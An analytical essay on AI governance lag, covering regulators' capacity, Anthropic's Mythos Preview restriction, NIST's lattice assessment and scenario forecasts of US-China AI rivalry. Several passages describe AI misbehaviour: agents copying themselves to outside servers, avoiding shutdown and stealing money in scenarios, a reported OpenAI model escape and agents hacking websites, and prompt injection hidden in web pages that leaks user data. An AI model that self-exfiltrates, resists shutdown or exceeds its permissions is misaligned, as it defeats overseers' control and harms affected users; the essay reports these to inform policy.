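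The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three bodies, but its main problem is a shortage of staff. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units that handle compliance and the risks of the most advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Lawfare cites a report by the research group Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the two figures cover roughly the same jobs, the planned hiring would close a little under half of the gap.

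The 2026 amendments give the AI Office more systems to supervise. If a national authority asks it to act against one of them, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. The preamble to the amending law says the Commission should give the office enough permanent technical staff, but the preamble is not binding and leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process.

### Talking for thirteen years

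International bodies have been quickest at producing studies and statements. Governments promised the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in September 2024, and the General Assembly settled its terms in August 2025. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, 22 months after the promise. A much smaller group of governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at the British summit in November 2023, and an interim edition came out about six months later. The UN panel is slower partly because almost every country has a say in it, which may also make its findings harder for a government to dismiss. Both efforts help governments notice and interpret changes in AI, but neither can make rules.

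Since the first AI summit, in Britain, governments have held others in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The summits' declarations are not binding, but governments can still find them hard to agree on. The Paris declaration called for AI to be transparent, safe and trustworthy. Startups Magazine notes that Britain and the United States refused to sign it over concerns about national security and global governance. The first summit had a more lasting domestic effect, because both countries announced their testing bodies around the time it was held.

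Governments have spent far longer discussing weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of talks, they agreed at a UN conference in Geneva to start drafting rules for these weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

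If the experts finish on time, they will produce a text in late 2028, and states would then have to ratify a treaty before it bound any of them. The convention governing the talks requires consensus, so one government can hold up all the others. Some of the delay therefore comes from states that understand the technology well and want to keep using it, and faster diplomacy or better evidence would not change their interests.

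### Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so good at hacking. The company gave selected organizations access so they could fix their software first. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was much better at finding them. Two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

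Anthropic acted first, and quickly, because it controlled the model and needed nobody's permission to hold it back. Governments mostly depended on its cooperation. A member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on such models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, answered that companies would have to comply with requests for information and access once the AI Office gained its full powers in August. Until then the EU had to rely on voluntary offers, such as Anthropic's offer to give the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos. In Washington, the testing center changed directors twice that same month, and Transformer attributes the first departure partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic.

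Anthropic's restraint also protected people only as long as Anthropic chose to continue it and no competitor had a similar model. A company with weaker finances or a less cautious board could have released the model, and no US federal law on AI would have required it to wait.

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 came out, the American government ordered the suspension of foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used the Commerce Department's existing power over exports, so it didn't have to wait for Congress. Government testers had apparently examined the model days earlier, but Transformer reports that their findings had little influence and that the outcome depended more on a struggle among advisers and business leaders close to the president. Financial Express describes the restrictions as temporary and links them to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. An order issued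 this quickly and for mixed reasons may do little to reduce risk, and developers will find it hard to plan around.

### Three days in December

NIST responded just as fast to a possible threat to encryption, and its response relied much more on expertise. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, presenting results found by an internal Claude model. Lattice cryptography is a family of encryption methods that are based on hard geometric problems and should resist even quantum computers. One paper described a new quantum attack on some of these problems. The United States has built its new encryption standards on lattices, so a serious weakness would affect banks, governments and nearly everyone who uses the internet.

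On December 3, NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. An independent panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, had also concluded that the attack did not break the standards. The panel expected the attack to improve, but advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards.

NIST could answer in three days partly because its specialists only had to work out whether a particular attack broke particular standards, and the papers came with computer-checked proofs. The specialists also knew the standards well, since NIST had spent eight years choosing them, from a public call for proposals in 2016 to publication in 2024. Officials who ask whether a new chatbot will make fraud worse face a broader question about a system they don't know nearly as well.

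This expertise has become scarcer. CyberScoop reports that the NIST laboratory for computing standards and testing lost about 89 people, almost a quarter of its staff, in the year to early 2026, leaving 289. The figures do not show how many of those who left worked on encryption.

NIST's statement would not count as a response under Liu's test for the end of a governance lag, because it changed no obligation. NIST had quickly noticed and interpreted a result that turned out to require no new rule. If the attack had broken the standards, the agency might have said so just as fast, but governments and companies would then have needed years to replace the encryption in their systems.

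### What the quick responses had in common

| Response | Time taken | Who acted | What they already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment of the lattice results | 3 days | NIST | Specialists who knew the standards |
| Suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models | 3 days after Fable 5's release | White House and Commerce Department | Legal power over exports |
| Restriction of Mythos Preview | Before any general release | Anthropic | Control of the model |
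| China's generative AI rules | 4 months | The Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies | Authority to issue rules without a vote |
| Postponement of the EU's high-risk rules | 8 months | EU institutions | A deadline and an existing law to amend |

In every case, those who acted quickly already had the authority they needed. The cases that took years involved creating that authority, whether through the AI Act, a federal law for the testing center or a treaty on weapons. Speed also depended on how easily the parties could agree. The EU's lawmaking procedure was the same in 2026 as in 2021, but the postponement raised fewer questions than a whole new law and had to pass by a fixed date to be of any use.

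Quick responses often provided little lasting protection. The EU spent most of its eight months postponing protections, while NIST only had to confirm that existing standards were sound. Anthropic could have ended its restriction at any time, and the export order was temporary. Only China's measures and the EU's ban on sexual images made without consent put new, lasting obligations on AI developers within a year, and both dealt with harms that officials could already see.

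## How forecasts link fast AI progress to rivalry and systemic risk

Public bodies have acted fastest on AI when they already had the authority to act. Nobody has authority over both the United States and China, so any rule that binds these two leading AI powers depends on what each hopes to gain and fears losing. Several scenario studies examine how those hopes and fears would change if AI progressed quickly.

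Three forecasts go into particular detail. In Take-Off and Transformation Economy, two of the British government's 2026 scenarios, cooperation between states has largely broken down. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), contains five scenarios with two endings each. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research organization, wrote eight scenarios for *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* and revised them after interviewing 26 experts. They chose the outcomes that would matter most, even if unlikely.

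*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the think tank CNAS, says that how AGI would affect competition between the two countries has been studied less rigorously than the technology itself. Much of the evidence for these scenarios therefore comes from historical comparisons and expert judgment.

### From a lead in AI to power

In many of these scenarios, a country that gets ahead in AI becomes richer and militarily stronger. This happens only if its lead is large, it puts its AI to use, and rivals can't copy it quickly. Pavel and colleagues describe such a world in The New '90s. American companies build AGI in close partnership with their government, and everyone else is more than a year behind in building it and years behind in applying it. AI speeds up research in materials, biology and manufacturing, and the resulting growth strengthens the American armed forces.

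Faster AI progress makes a lead of the same length more valuable. If AI capability doubles every 12 months, a country six months ahead has AI that is 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every three months, a six-month lead makes it four times as capable. A government might tolerate being six months behind in the first case but panic in the second.

Pavel and colleagues support this link by citing the history of semiconductors, in which steady American investment during the Cold War produced a lead with both military and commercial uses. They also cite research finding that existing AI tools raise productivity by 14 percent. That finding is good evidence that AI is useful, but it only weakly supports the idea that the country that invents AI keeps most of the benefit, since companies elsewhere can often buy the same tools.

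The authors doubt that leading is enough, because a fast follower might gain most of what AI offers unless it lacks the computing power to catch up. CFG explores this possibility in its Arms Race scenario, in which Chinese agents steal several American models and China has fully caught up by June 2027. But China struggles to run the models efficiently on its own chips and later falls behind again. It keeps its advantages in drones, manufacturing and electricity supply throughout.

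How widely a country uses AI may matter as much to its power as whether it has the best model. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, lists relative economic and military decline from slow or inadequate adoption among the main risks to nations. In Slow Burn, the mildest of the British scenarios, China is good at deploying technology on a large scale and so becomes more competitive with the United States, even though AI progress has slowed.

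### Fear of falling behind

A government that thinks the winner will take everything has a reason to neglect safety. In Take-Off, the Government Office for Science describes an arms race as tense as the Cold War. States behave recklessly because even a small lead could let one of them blind another's defenses with cyberattacks. A leaked memo suggests that the leading AI tried to copy itself to an outside server, but people dismiss the incident as isolated and the race continues. In CFG's scenario, also called Take-off, developers check their models only for immediate misuse because nobody will accept a delay that might give a rival a six-month lead.

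This depends on leaders believing that coming first brings a lasting advantage, that safety work takes time they can't spare, and that the other side won't slow down.

RAND has run a series of exercises that put people in a similar position, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*. Participants face an acute crisis for American national or economic security that is also a step toward transformative AI. A simulated national security adviser leads them as they work out what the crisis means. Real officials would face lawyers, budgets and allies that an exercise can leave out, so even a careful exercise is limited evidence of what a government would do.

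Safety and speed may conflict less than the story implies. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management are core parts of a competitive national strategy. An army gains little from a targeting system that its officers can't trust. AI companies have also shown some willingness to slow down together, as when three of Anthropic's main competitors backed its chief executive's call for slower progress.

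In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. The contributors disagree about whether the greater danger is the race itself or the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. If the ambiguous period is more dangerous, there is a case for getting through it quickly, but doing so would not be worthwhile if the resulting systems were impossible to control.

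Pavel and colleagues suggest that perceptions of AGI's value could drive a conflict more than its actual abilities. In one of the RAND scenarios, Mushroom Cloud Computing, China concludes that it is about to fall permanently behind and might threaten or use force against Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. They compare this to Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941 under American economic pressure, but note that China's position differs greatly from Japan's because China has nuclear weapons and is deeply integrated into the world economy.

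CFG's scenarios provide little evidence that fast progress leads to an arms race, because they assume the rivalry from the start. Arms Race begins with the premise that both governments think advanced AI could decide which country is militarily superior. In the British scenario Open Frontier, by contrast, geopolitical conflict is one reason AI progress slows, though faster progress might also cause rivalry.

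### Depending on a few suppliers

Most countries will not build frontier AI, and their main worry is access. In Transformation Economy, two American companies make the systems most people rely on, while freely downloadable models are about 18 months behind. Britain cannot build enough data centers because of high energy prices and planning constraints, so it rents computing power from elsewhere in Europe and profits flow abroad. Some countries' access to the best systems depends on whether their foreign policy aligns with the supplier's.

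Dependence on foreign AI companies can make existing laws unenforceable. In CFG's Silicon Blackmail, five American companies dominate AI. The European Commission responds to new American restrictions with surprise audits and steeper penalties, and two of the five suspend their European operations. The other three lobby for weaker rules and hint that they will leave too. When the Commission refuses, American companies begin pausing services within weeks, and Europe scrambles to keep essential digital services running. The EU in this scenario understands the problem and has passed laws against it, but it still lacks governance capacity because it can't withstand the consequences of enforcing them.

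The American order that suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed how quickly access can disappear. It affected only the newest systems, but a foreign hospital or ministry that had just built a service around them would have had no time to prepare.

A supplier has much less leverage if its customers can go elsewhere. In the other ending of the same CFG scenario, a European company trains a competitive model on a European computing cluster, and officials in Brussels resist American lobbying. One American company carries out its threat to leave, but the other four stay. Both endings begin with American restrictions on open models, so much of the difference between them comes from whether a good substitute exists.

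Countries that replace American AI systems may come to depend on their new suppliers. In Open Frontier, AI has many suppliers, and middle powers rely less on the United States. But Chinese systems become the default outside the United States and Europe, which gives Beijing influence over the countries that use them. Western rules also have little effect on the leading Chinese developers.

### Military decisions in seconds

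AI can process sensor data and suggest targets much faster than people can. In Open Frontier, many steps in surveillance and target selection take seconds instead of hours, though people are still involved in the decisions. The risk grows if armies let machines act without human approval, the machines sometimes make mistakes, and the other side's machines react before anyone can correct the error.

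The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* gives the example of an automated warning system that misreads a missile test. An adversary's AI responds defensively, and a technical error starts a conflict that neither government wanted. Giving people the final say may not prevent this, because AI can also fabricate orders and convincing battlefield footage.

CFG's Hot War takes automation further. In its scenario, China invades Taiwan in 2028, after both sides have automated much of their command structures, and retaliatory strikes launch within seconds. China then bombs American data centers because the American military depends on the AI running there. Washington warns that it will treat another attack on the data centers as a nuclear first strike. As an army relies more on AI, its enemy has more reason to attack the ordinary-looking data centers that run it.

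Speed and escalation are separate problems. Suppose each side answers an attack with one *k* times as large, so that after *n* exchanges the attacks are *k*^*n* times their original size. If *k* is 0.5, they shrink to about a thousandth of that size after ten exchanges, however fast the machines are. If *k* is 1.5, they grow to about 58 times that size. Leaders have ten days to stop this growth if each exchange takes a day, but less than a minute if each takes five seconds. Automation is therefore most dangerous when armies have programmed their systems to answer each attack with a larger one.

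Both sides in the war in Ukraine already use AI for intelligence, autonomous systems and cyber operations, and the World Economic Forum reports that some countries are starting to introduce it into parts of nuclear command and control. Pavel and colleagues cite research on "automation bias," people's tendency to accept a machine's judgment. This bias is more common when people have to decide quickly or can't easily check the answer, as in a missile attack. A rule that a person must approve each strike may therefore protect less than it seems to.

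This evidence makes miscalculation plausible, but it includes no case in which AI turned a crisis into a war. Faster analysis might also prevent errors by giving leaders better information and more time to think. Even in Hot War, the AI systems recommend ways to calm the conflict as well as escalate it. In Slow Burn, states frequently use AI to hack one another, but strong AI defenses prevent serious escalation.

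### Is AI safer in a few hands or many?

Pavel and colleagues call the degree of centralization perhaps the most important factor in how AGI affects world politics. They combine two levels of centralization with four outcomes.

| Outcome | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
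| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Every outcome appears in both columns because the authors filled in the whole grid, so the scenarios can't show that centralization determines the result. The outcomes also depend heavily on other assumptions. In the Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap and easy to copy, so criminals and reckless developers can have it too. In the Coalition scenario, defenses keep pace with attacks, and American and allied companies can safely spread the technology. In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, which is why the American government keeps control. In the AGI Coup, a few companies build systems they cannot control.

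The three studies attach different dangers to each arrangement.

| Study | If a few control AI | If many do |
|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues | China dominates, a rival attacks to avoid being left behind, or AGI takes control from its developers | Two superpowers compete without safeguards, or states lose control to smaller groups |
| Government Office for Science | Other countries become dependent; in Take-Off, one uncontrolled system runs critical services | Criminals and hostile states launch frequent attacks, and some AI agents escape control |
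| CFG | Companies threaten to withdraw services from Europe | Hackers use open models to cripple businesses; terrorists use one to make a virus |

The disagreement arises partly because the two groups define concentration differently. RAND classifies a contest between two equal superpowers as decentralized, while the British team places a world with two leading American companies at the most concentrated end of its scale.

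Each team also writes for a different audience. RAND ranks outcomes by American power, and one of its most favorable is a world in which the United States controls the best AI and decides who may use it. Seen from Brussels, American dominance leads to Silicon Blackmail. In Take-Off, which gives London's view, Britain and the other Five Eyes countries get limited access several months after the American government, and middle powers have lost much of their influence. A European ministry should be careful about adopting the American ranking of these futures.

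The risk of accidents and misuse depends on both the number of developers and how careful they are. If each developer independently has a 2 percent chance of releasing something dangerous in a given year, the chance of at least one such release is about 6 percent with three developers and 45 percent with 30. But if a race makes the three developers careless and raises each one's chance to 10 percent, the total rises to 27 percent. An arms race can therefore undo much of the benefit of concentration, and in Take-Off the two occur together.

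Dispersed AI reduces dependence and the risk of abuse of power, because no single company or government can cut everyone off. CFG says open models encourage innovation and prevent power from concentrating, but require strong defenses against misuse. Whether centralized or dispersed AI is more dangerous therefore depends largely on whether a country is better prepared for attacks or for losing a supplier.

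### How one failure reaches many users

Systemic risk can arise even without war. The simplest cause is that many organizations rely on the same AI. Suppose ten payment companies each face a 1 percent chance that their AI will fail in a given year. The table compares ten companies using independent systems with ten companies sharing one system.

| | Ten separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
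| Average number of companies affected each year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one company is affected | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten are affected | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1% |

When ten companies share a system, failures are rarer, but each one stops all ten. Each company's own chance of failure is 1 percent either way, so a company that considers only its own risk has little reason to pay for a separate system, and the total risk is left to a regulator. A shared supplier might be more reliable because it can afford better engineers, but even if its risk were ten times lower, all ten companies would still be far more likely to fail at once than with separate systems.

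AI systems from different suppliers can still share the same flaws. In CFG's Take-off, developers adapt a few openly released models into thousands of personalized agents. Agents built on the same model could share a flaw in it, and nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. A company that hosts a single model for all its customers can repair it once. Dispersed ownership reduces the risk that one company's outage affects everybody, but it can make a common flaw much harder to remove.

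Attackers can also exploit shared software. In Transformation Economy, businesses quickly connect AI to payment systems and other critical infrastructure, so a successful cyberattack could do more damage. CFG describes attackers who hide instructions in ordinary websites, so that an AI agent reading the page follows them and leaks its user's information. Companies in the scenario find no fundamental fix, so they use smaller models to monitor the main ones and intervene.

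The response to an attack can add to the damage. In CFG's Decentralised Mayhem, a group strips the safeguards from a powerful open model, and hackers use it against retailers, logistics networks and local governments. Intruders later compromise thousands of American servers. The authorities contain the breach by shutting down the infected infrastructure, which causes billions of dollars in collateral damage because other people depended on it.

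Automated systems can also trigger failures in one another. In Open Frontier, these failures sometimes spread through groups of AI agents until their operators lose control. Some of the runaway systems then coordinate many copies of themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown. In a smaller real-world case, OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

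An AI accident that two friendly countries would settle with a phone call could become a military crisis between rivals. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion wasn't an attack.

### What the Global Risks Report measures

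The World Economic Forum surveys people in business, government, universities and other organizations about 33 global risks. The ranking of one, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", depends heavily on the question asked.

| Question | Rank of AI |
|---|---|
| Which risk is most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026? | 8th |
| How severe will each risk be over two years? | 30th |
| How severe will each risk be over ten years? | 5th |

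AI rises further than any other risk between the two-year and ten-year rankings. Its average severity score also had one of the largest increases, so the rise does not merely reflect changes in how other risks ranked.

The severity rankings measure expected harm, not probability. According to the World Economic Forum's account of its method, respondents rated the likely impact of each risk from 1 to 7, and the organization averaged the scores. Someone who thought an AI catastrophe had a 5 percent chance of happening could give the same score as someone who thought it almost certain, if they expected similar harm. The question about 2026 comes closer to measuring likelihood, but each person could choose only one risk. AI came eighth with 4 percent of the answers, or about 50 people.

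The two-year rank probably understates concern about AI. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents saw AI's harms as distant or counted them under other risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation. Misinformation ranked second over two years and cyber insecurity sixth, and AI contributes to both. The answers are also dated, since the organization collected them between August 12 and September 22, 2025, before the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and the escape of an OpenAI model became public.

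The respondents' answers don't fit the scenarios very well, and they only weakly support the idea that more powerful AI will steadily intensify rivalry. Respondents ranked "geoeconomic confrontation," the use of trade, finance and other economic tools against rivals, first over two years but 19th over ten. It was the only risk they expected to become less severe, even though they expected AI to become much more harmful. Perhaps they see today's trade conflicts as temporary, or think of AI mainly as a danger to jobs and public trust.

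### Why rivals sometimes agree

RAND compares the race toward AGI to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, even though both would be better off cooperating. The payoffs in the table are invented, and the American payoff is listed first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| The United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

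Whatever China does, the United States gains a point by racing, and the same is true of China. Both therefore race and end up with 2 points each instead of the 3 they would get if neither raced. A treaty could help, but each side would be tempted to cheat unless the other could check its compliance.

In CFG's *Arms Race*, China proposes a joint pause on military AI in July 2028 and links it to its behavior toward Taiwan. The United States refuses because it has no reliable way to verify compliance, and in one ending China invades Taiwan a month later. RAND's *The Corked Bottle* is slightly more hopeful. A serious AI accident leads to a treaty that lets inspectors monitor data centers. The treaty slows development, but both countries secretly continue some of the forbidden work and remain suspicious of each other.

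In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends a model of the race to include misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to others, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. To see why, suppose that in the example above, each country that races also inflicts an expected loss of *r* on both. A country that races still gains one point, but it now also loses *r*. If both governments believe that *r* is greater than 1, each prefers to hold back even if it doesn't trust the other. If only one believes this, that country holds back while its rival races.

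Cold War rivals sometimes agreed on arms control. In 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Pavel and colleagues note that the nuclear powers restricted the technology's spread without agreeing to eliminate it. In the 1980s, Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on intermediate-range missiles while they continued to develop other weapons. Neither agreement required a country to give up its whole advantage.

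CFG imagines a similar bargain in Diplomacy. An AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000 before its developer stops it. The damage is small, but the incident frightens the public and puts AI safety at the top of the diplomatic agenda. The American and Chinese presidents later agree to keep their most capable new models from the public and to ban large open models. They accept these limits to keep AI from terrorists, but both countries continue developing more powerful systems internally and reject limits that might help their rival.

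Current talks between the United States and China follow much the same pattern. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. According to the Chinese account reported in *Always under human control* (Stan, 2026), Xi said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence."

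They met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterward, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Xi called for AI to remain under human control. But Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The two governments are trying to reduce shared dangers while still competing for the lead.

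The understanding on military AI would be hard to verify, since an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's. It also leaves room for disagreement about which actions are "major." The incident channel is more practical, but the investor Stephen Wu told reporters before the Shenzhen meeting that its value would depend on what counts as an incident and who responds on each side. A stolen model, an intrusion by an AI agent and a market crash might each need to be handled by different officials.

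Neither agreement shortens governance lag much by itself, because neither puts an enforced obligation on AI developers, but both came quickly. In CFG's Diplomacy, the two presidents get an AI hotline only after the Nova incident in late 2027. The real governments agreed to create one in September 2026, about two months after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped its control. That incident may not have prompted the agreement, since other pressures, including trade, had already brought the leaders together.

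Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve the talks, and that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. By his reasoning, the talks could suffer if China catches up. The Government Office for Science thinks China is more likely to catch up if AI progress slows, so a slowdown might give governments more time to write joint rules but make Washington less willing to accept them.

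## Whether institutions can catch up

Governments can narrow the gap with AI by responding faster or by having more time to respond. Some researchers expect businesses and public bodies to adopt AI so gradually that institutions will have decades to adjust. Others want laws that can change without a new vote, officials who use AI in their own work, or limits on how fast companies develop AI.

### Decades to adjust

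Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, made the best-known case that AI's effects will be slow in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which changed the world enormously. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and people using those products. A company can release a better model overnight, but a hospital that buys it still has to learn where it fails, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

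Their main precedent is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. The large gains came only after owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Progress is also slow where errors can cause serious harm. AlphaZero learned games such as chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them learn from unlimited mistakes on the road.

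The faster a technology is adopted, the more widespread its problems are by the time a law is in place. Suppose adoption follows an S-shaped curve, and a government starts work on a law when 10 percent of employers use the technology. The table shows the share of employers using it 40 months later, which is how long the EU's AI Act took to go from proposal to law.

| Time for use to rise from 10% to 90% | Share using it after 40 months |
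|---|---|
| 20 years | 19% |
| 10 years | 32% |
| 5 years | 68% |

Early data on adoption support both sides. About 40 percent of American adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20 percent in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that trying a chatbot is much cheaper than buying a computer was, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people use each one. Thoughtworks' *Is AI governance even the right conversation?* reports that business adoption passed 50 percent in May 2026, according to an index from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Although adoption has been widespread, AI assisted with only 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025. Most of the disruption that labor ministries worry about would come from more extensive use.

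The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, rejects this argument in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputing both that advanced AI spreads slowly and that strict speed limits hold back its progress. A good reason to doubt the comparison with electricity is that an AI agent can rewrite a company's old software and help write the training manual, while an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that organizations never write down much of what they know, so an agent has to learn it on the job, one organization at a time.

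They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. That already looks doubtful, because AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. This weakens their view that people are close to the limit of what is possible in such fields, but it has little bearing on how quickly institutions such as hospitals can reorganize.

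Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a version of the argument that fits recent progress better. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but still think that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. They criticize both people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed. In their example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years. Defenders of the present system often stop there, but Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators could make the trials faster.

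They also say that institutions need serious reform. The habits that slow a hospital's adoption of AI can also slow a ministry's response to it, so slow adoption gives governments time to respond, but they may not use it.

### Attackers don't need slow adoption

A criminal with a capable model can use it to attack a hospital the same day, whether or not anyone else has adopted AI. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They argue for calm about jobs because they expect adoption to be slow, but their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability and on how well society can withstand attacks.

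They call this last quality resilience, and consider it the best answer to the pacing problem because much of it doesn't depend on predicting what AI will do next. When computer worms spread across the early internet, software companies wrote safer operating systems, released fixes faster and paid outsiders to report flaws, while governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools have long found flaws faster than any person could, and defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker needs supplies, equipment and practical skill as well as information.

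AI is already helping defenders find flaws. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's system found nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system, confirmed them and drafted repairs. But somebody still has to install each repair, so slow adoption hurts defenders. Suppose criminals need three days to turn a published repair into an attack, and a hospital needs 30 days to install it. The hospital is exposed for 27 days. If AI cuts the criminals' time to an hour, the exposure grows to almost 30 days, but it falls to about five if the hospital also starts installing repairs within five days.

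Schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies are the least prepared, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect a smooth transition for them. The main weakness of their plan is that it needs legislators to provide money, agencies to work together and someone to run early warning systems. They acknowledge that the American government is bad at this, and blame decades of accumulated veto points and procedure. Their alternative to emergency powers thus depends on the governance capacity that is in doubt. The plan does have advantages. A hospital can improve its own defenses without waiting for Congress, and early warnings, backups and faster repairs are worth having even if AI progress stalls.

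### Rules that can change

Legislators can also shorten the lag by deciding some things in advance. The table lists four ways to do this.

| Method | How it saves time | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Broad duties, such as taking reasonable care | They cover a new system at once, so nobody has to pass a law | Companies may not know what the duty requires until a regulator or judge tells them |
| Delegated powers | An agency updates the details without a new law | Unelected officials make more of the choices |
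| Review dates | Legislators have to reconsider a rule even if no scandal forces them to | Companies can't rely on the rule lasting, and lobbyists get another chance |
| Triggers agreed in advance | A measured event brings a prepared rule into force | The measure may be wrong, and legislators commit themselves before they know the circumstances |

Legal certainty has practical value. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that registered drones and certified pilots in the United States rose rapidly in number after regulators set clear rules for small drones in 2016. But precise rules can lock in the wrong categories. Classing all AI in hiring or insurance as high-risk, for example, groups software that scans paper forms with software that decides whom to reject. A broad duty avoids this mistake because it can require more of the second system than of the first, but it leads to more argument over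 how much more.

Delegated powers save time only when officials use them. The European Commission can change the AI Act's training-compute threshold without a new law, but it left the threshold alone long after experts had called for an update. It has since promised, in an April 2026 communication, to propose fewer such powers, seeking them only where "strictly necessary", and asked Parliament and the Council to show the same discipline. The aim is to stop EU law from becoming too long and complex, but a short law that the Commission can't update itself may go out of date sooner.

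Private bodies fill in many of the details by writing technical standards, and the EU postponed its high-risk requirements partly because standards were late. In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time to develop a standard from about six years to four, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). If AI capability doubles every 12 months, it grows 64-fold in six years and 16-fold in four, so the reform would help a great deal but still leave standards far behind.

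A review can loosen a rule as easily as tighten it. The EU is now conducting a large review to simplify its laws, which *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) describes as weakening privacy law and delaying the AI Act. Industry thinks the campaign is too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far. Anyone who adds review dates to an AI law to strengthen protection should expect others to use those reviews to push for weaker rules.

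Triggers could save the most time. The government in the earlier example took 42 months to respond to a change. Suppose it had written the rule beforehand, had a regulator ready, and needed only two months to confirm a measurement and six to give companies notice. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow fourfold before the rule applied, compared with about 1,400-fold over 42 months.

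The EU came close to adopting a modest trigger when the Commission proposed tying the requirements for high-risk AI systems to the readiness of standards. According to Digital Policy Alert, the requirements would have started six months after a Commission decision for uses such as hiring and 12 months after it for regulated products, or on a fixed date for each if that came sooner. Legislators kept only the fixed dates, which companies could plan around.

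A trigger based on AI's abilities is harder to define. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest one in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. They would date the start of an "intelligence explosion," in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, to when AI has automated half of machine-learning researchers' labor. At OpenAI, agents supplied about three-quarters of the research hours in August 2026, but people supplied most of the main ideas. A law with this trigger would already apply to OpenAI if labor were measured in hours, but might not apply for years if it were measured in main ideas.

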